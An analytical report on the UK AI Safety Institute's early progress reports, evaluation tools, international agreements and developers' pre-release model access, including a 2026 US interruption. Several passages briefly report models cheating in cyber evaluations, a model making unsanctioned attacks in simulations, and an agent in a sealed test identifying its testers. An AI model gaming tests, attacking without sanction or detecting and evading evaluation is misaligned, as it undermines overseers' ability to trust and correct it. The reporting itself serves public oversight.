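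Inspect has probably lasted best of the three products. By November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading AI developers were using it, and the institute was releasing dozens of ready-made tests for it. Inspect has since gained tools for testing agents safely and for analysing records of what they did. Outsiders could run the public challenges in Inspect, but they could not check the 2024 results because they could not see the private questions or know which model was Purple.

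The third product was only partly the institute's. Governments at Bletchley had agreed to commission a review of the scientific evidence on AI risk, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chaired the review and led the drafting team. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN took part. The institute provided the secretariat, and Bengio sat on its advisory board.

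The interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI came out on 17 May 2024. It covered the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, assessed technical ways of reducing the risks and set out where scientists disagreed. Hogarth left the word "interim" out of his opening summary for the AI Safety Institute but included it further down.

### Agreements with governments

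In the fourth report, in May 2024, Hogarth reported agreements with the United States and Canada instead of a count of partners. The British and American institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly, share research and exchange staff. An initial agreement with Canada, announced on the day of the report, covered secondments and sharing expertise. Hogarth did not mention a collaboration with Inria, France's national institute for digital research, which the British institute had announced in February. He presented the planned San Francisco office as a way to recruit and to work "hand in glove with the US".

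The American agreement led to several joint testing exercises by November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung. The cooperation continued after the governments that signed the agreement had left office. In July 2026, the institute and CAISI, the renamed American body, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

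Hogarth also hoped to build a network of similar institutes, and by November 2024 there were ten. The network still meets, most recently in Seoul in July 2026, but is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its name, like the British institute's, no longer includes the word "safety".

### "Maybe agents"

In the fourth report, under the heading "What's next? Maybe agents", Hogarth wrote that he thought the next generation of models might produce "truly capable agentic systems", which could carry out harmful actions for a malicious user rather than only supply information. He expected large improvements once the big developers concentrated on agents, but was unsure what agents would be able to do by the end of 2025.

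He was right about the direction, and his "maybe" was too cautious. The rise from under 5% to over 40% on hour-long software tasks happened within his time frame. But he gave no figures or probabilities, so his prediction would have been hard to get wrong. The institute had also done substantial work on the subject. Hogarth placed its agents "firmly in the top 3" on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, where they scored 25%, compared with 32% for the leader and 24% for the next team.

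Hogarth's forecast was about people misusing agents. He did not discuss agents doing harm that nobody had asked for, although the institute's technical post of the same day mentioned that risk. Some of the most serious findings of 2026 concern this unrequested harm. In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The incident in its own cyber test that summer was another example, and in September it found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

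### Are model evaluations enough?

Three days before the fourth report, the independent research body behind the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that tests of this kind cannot establish whether AI is safe. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people working on evaluations, and gave three main reasons:

- Developers can game a test by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to use.
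- Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so a result for one version may not hold for the version that the public uses.
- Safety depends on where and how people use a system. A test of GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it.

The institute partly answered the first point by writing its own questions and keeping them secret. It had little answer to the second in the April 2024 results, because readers could not tell which models or versions it had tested. Hogarth largely conceded the third point. He wrote in the fourth report that many risks "won't be inherent to the model" and would come from how people deployed it, and he announced a new programme on society's resilience.

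The AI Safety Institute also did not claim to certify anything. It warned in its technical post that the work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'", and Ilott and Leung repeated this in their anniversary post. The Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed mainly about what should follow. It wanted the government to test products in context, working with each sector's regulators, and to have legal powers to block a release. It considered a testing regime meaningless without such powers.

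That seems too strong. The institute gave each developer detailed findings about its model, and a company can fix a weakness without a legal order. Governments can also learn from trends even if they can't ban anything. But the critics were right that a bad result did not oblige anybody to act. The Ada Lovelace Institute developed its case in a longer study that July, and ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* summarised its conclusion that evaluations need to be used alongside other governance tools.

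The institute's later work revealed two difficulties that the critics did not list. In mid-2026 it showed that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes how capable the agent appears. The agents tested in April 2024 worked under such limits, so their scores may have been too low. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out the name of the organisation testing it despite the institute's initial precautions.

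## Access to companies' models, from promise to practice

A government team cannot test an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees, so companies controlled whether Hogarth's team could do its main job, regardless of its progress on staff, partners and test design. He raised access in all four reports, usually in a sentence or two, and his claims did not grow steadily stronger from one to the next.

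### How the wording changed

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth wrote that leading companies "have already committed to giving us deep model access". He did not explain what "deep" meant. His stated aim was for government researchers not to be "constrained in their ability to work on model evaluations".

Seven weeks later, in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), he wrote that the Taskforce had been working with the companies since June "to secure this world first model access". The Taskforce probably had little or no special access by late October, since it was still working to secure it. The September sentence was not false, because it described only a commitment, but it would have led a casual reader to overestimate the Taskforce's access.

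Hogarth (2024) made the strongest claim of the series in *Third progress report*: "We have started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies." In the AI Safety Institute's fourth report, in May, however, he mentioned only one such test, on "a frontier model before it was deployed", which the Chancellor had already announced in the Budget. He did not name the model or its developer, and gave no results. The detailed results that the institute published that day came from five models that were already publicly available.

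The four reports together establish one completed test of an unreleased model in the team's first 11 months. The change from plural to singular could have an innocent explanation. The institute might have started several tests by February and finished one by May, or companies might have allowed Hogarth to mention only one. He wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" and promised to share more later.

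### What the companies had promised

Rishi Sunak announced the original pledge in a speech at London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, saying that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". This wording is loose, and a company could arguably honour it by giving government researchers priority access to a model it had just released. Sunak did not use the word "deep", but Hogarth wrote of "deep" access in September and "early and deeper" access in October. The companies may have offered deeper access in private, but the public pledge did not promise it.

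The "world first" was that a government would test models before release, as outside testing was not itself a new idea. Hogarth noted in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report that ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release.

The companies made a second commitment at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Hogarth described it in three ways:

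- nine companies would cooperate with governments on testing their newest models, both ahead of release and afterwards (February 2024)
- companies agreed "that governments should test their models before they are released" (later in the same report)
- 11 countries and the leading companies agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations" (May 2024)

The second version is much stronger than the others because it implies that companies had accepted government testing as a condition of releasing a model. The text is closer to the third. Sunak issued it as a chair's statement after a summit session, and it was not a contract. Companies and governments recognised that both had a role in testing new models and said they would work together on it. The statement set no deadlines, did not specify how much access a company should give, and included no penalty for refusing.

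It also described a growing role for governments in seeing that outsiders evaluate models developed in their own countries, and in sharing the results with others where appropriate. Most leading developers are American. On a strict reading, then, companies had not promised that the British institute in particular would test every important model, and the American government had a good claim to test those developers' models first.

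### Kinds of access

"Access" can mean several things, and a tester can learn much more from some than from others.

| Kind of access | What a tester can learn | Evidence in the four reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through a public interface | How the released product behaves and what it refuses to do | Clear: the April 2024 tests used public models |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | None |
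| The weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | How the model arrives at its answers, and how it behaves after retraining | None, though Hogarth planned research of this kind |
| Time before release | Any of the above, while the company can still fix problems | One test, of an unnamed model |

If a model refuses to answer a question about making a pathogen, a safety tester with ordinary access can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. Testing a version without safeguards shows which is true, and the tester doesn't have to work on jailbreaks for days first.

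Researchers can study a model most deeply when they have its weights. Hogarth planned to retrain models and examine their inner workings, but researchers can do both with models whose weights are public, so his plans don't prove that any company had offered its weights.

Companies have good reason to guard their weights, since anyone who steals them has the model, and giving copies to a government would create another target for theft. Geoffrey Irving, who has since left the institute, told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

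The length of access can matter as much as its depth. A team with a few days can run question sets, but it will struggle to build good tools for an agent or to study whether novices do better with the model's help. A company is also unlikely to delay a launch over a problem found the night before. Hogarth never disclosed how long his team had with the unreleased model.

### The dispute of spring 2024

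In April 2024, between the third and fourth reports, POLITICO reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet fulfilled the pledge that Sunak had announced ten months earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told POLITICO that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. A commenter on an online forum later said that insiders had privately denied the story.

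POLITICO's account deserves more weight than the denials. Its named journalists had an Anthropic co-founder on the record about the difficulties, while the denials came second-hand from anonymous sources. The fourth report, published a few weeks later, also fits POLITICO's version. If several companies had given his team access, Hogarth would have had good reason to correct a damaging story. He could have given a number without naming the companies, but he mentioned only one model.

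That is still not proof. Confidentiality agreements might have stopped Hogarth from giving even a number, and people can honestly disagree about what counts as access. An official might not agree with a company that letting the institute try an early version for two days was cooperation. POLITICO was probably right that most companies had not given the institute substantial access, but the word "only" is harder to confirm.

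In its report on the governance of AI, published in late May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern about "suggestions" that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish that developer's reasons. The committee regarded a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement, which is a stronger reading than the agreement's text supports. It had not established that any developer refused, so its report does not independently confirm POLITICO's claim.

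Sunak had already called a general election by then. Labour won it and inherited the committee's request, but does not seem to have published a list of refusals.

### Named tests and larger counts

Access improved considerably in the autumn of 2024. The British and American institutes, which had agreed that April to work together, jointly tested two models before release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published the results in November and December, shortly after each launch. For the first time, outsiders could see which models the British institute had tested before release and what it had found. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that, according to POLITICO, had given no pre-release access in the spring.

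The institute's own counts are less informative. It had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024 and over 30 by December 2025. These totals include models that were already public, such as the five from April 2024, so they don't show how often companies gave early access. A quick check also counts the same as a month of intensive work. The institute evaluated about 15 models a year in both periods, although it was growing. It may have used the extra staff to test each model more thoroughly.

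There is better evidence that early access was useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing DSIT's latest annual report, wrote that the institute had identified dozens of vulnerabilities when evaluating unreleased models. A company can fix such weaknesses before the public or an attacker can use the model. By 2025, some of the access was deeper than any described in Hogarth's reports. That September, Anthropic described giving government testers several versions of its systems, including some with no protections.

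### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The British institute had not tested it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed the news from the Financial Times and noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing.

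In a brief public explanation, Anthropic said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

The British government played the matter down. In *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report carried by AJ Bell, the Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It added that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked in the Commons about the missing model, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also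 help to keep people safer.

The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when POLITICO reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request to ensure that American systems were secure before partners got the models. Stan (2026) collected the responses in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment to POLITICO, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

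A senior American official gave POLITICO a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and added that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American officials had finished their own review first. The policy may have been newer, or applied less consistently, than the official implied.

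OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched new models two days before the story broke. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) listed them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute could presumably still test these as a customer, but it stood to lose testing time before release and whatever deeper access the companies normally gave. Mythos 5.1 was a more serious loss because the institute could not get access just by signing up.

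On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, whose account appears in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher relayed the Telegraph's explanation that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes. He also wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but the other accounts describe a request. "Request" is the safer word because no law or formal order is known, although a company that needs the government's goodwill may treat a request much like an order.

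Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the gap between the POLITICO and Telegraph stories, so it measures how long the public knew about the problem. The interruption lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and the institute would normally have expected access before then.

Hogarth had written about access as a matter between the British government and the companies, with the United States as a partner in the work. By 2026 the US government could interrupt that access without asking the British government or the companies. It had already shown that it could in June, when it temporarily barred foreign users from two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

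### Should the institute have legal powers?

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would turn the voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. Neither has happened, so companies still choose whether to share their models, and the institute is still part of a government department.

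Ministers stopped answering questions about the plan directly, but never explicitly announced that they had dropped it. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's commitment to scientific research. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the point-of-use argument in April 2026, this time for "the vast majority" of systems.

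That argument works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, which has an obvious user and often a regulator, but badly for a general-purpose model that might help someone attack a power station, because the point of use is too late to prevent the harm. The ministers' words "most" and "vast majority" allow exceptions, and frontier models are the obvious candidate.

Their position has softened a little since. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported in September that the government had not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks. In October, according to Butcher, Narayan was preparing to warn that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But the legal changes he planned concerned how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, and would not give the institute any access.

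MPs made the most authoritative case for legal powers in November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute but warned that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when official and company assessments differ. It listed the lack of statutory powers for access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and listed the power to halt a release separately. Parliament could give the institute a right to test models without letting anyone block their release.

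If Parliament created a right to test, it could specify the kinds of access and a minimum period before release, which neither the June pledge nor the Bletchley statement did. Refusing access would be a breach of the law rather than a matter for anonymous briefings. Companies that cooperate would also no longer carry a burden that less scrupulous rivals can avoid.

The main difficulty is jurisdiction, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's legal reach, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might then launch late in Britain or not at all. Such a rule would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. And if the White House objects to a test that British law requires, the company would have to go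 against one government, probably the British one.

Forcing companies to give access might also damage a useful relationship. Engineers who want the institute's help can explain how their safeguards work and supply special versions of a model, while a company acting on legal advice might hand over only the minimum. This objection seems weaker, since companies could still offer more than the law required, and would have a reason to if they expected the institute to find problems worth fixing.

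A right to test would therefore have helped most in the situation POLITICO described in 2024, when companies were slow to give access to their models, and least in September 2026, when the obstacle was another government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's AI testing industry and to research neglected problems, such as how to trace what AI agents do. That would make the institute more resilient, but it would not replace examining a dangerous model before its general release.

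An agreement between governments would address the American problem more directly. Burnham has pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, and the committee has called for evidence on a global convention. Donald Trump, whose consent would matter most, has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves.
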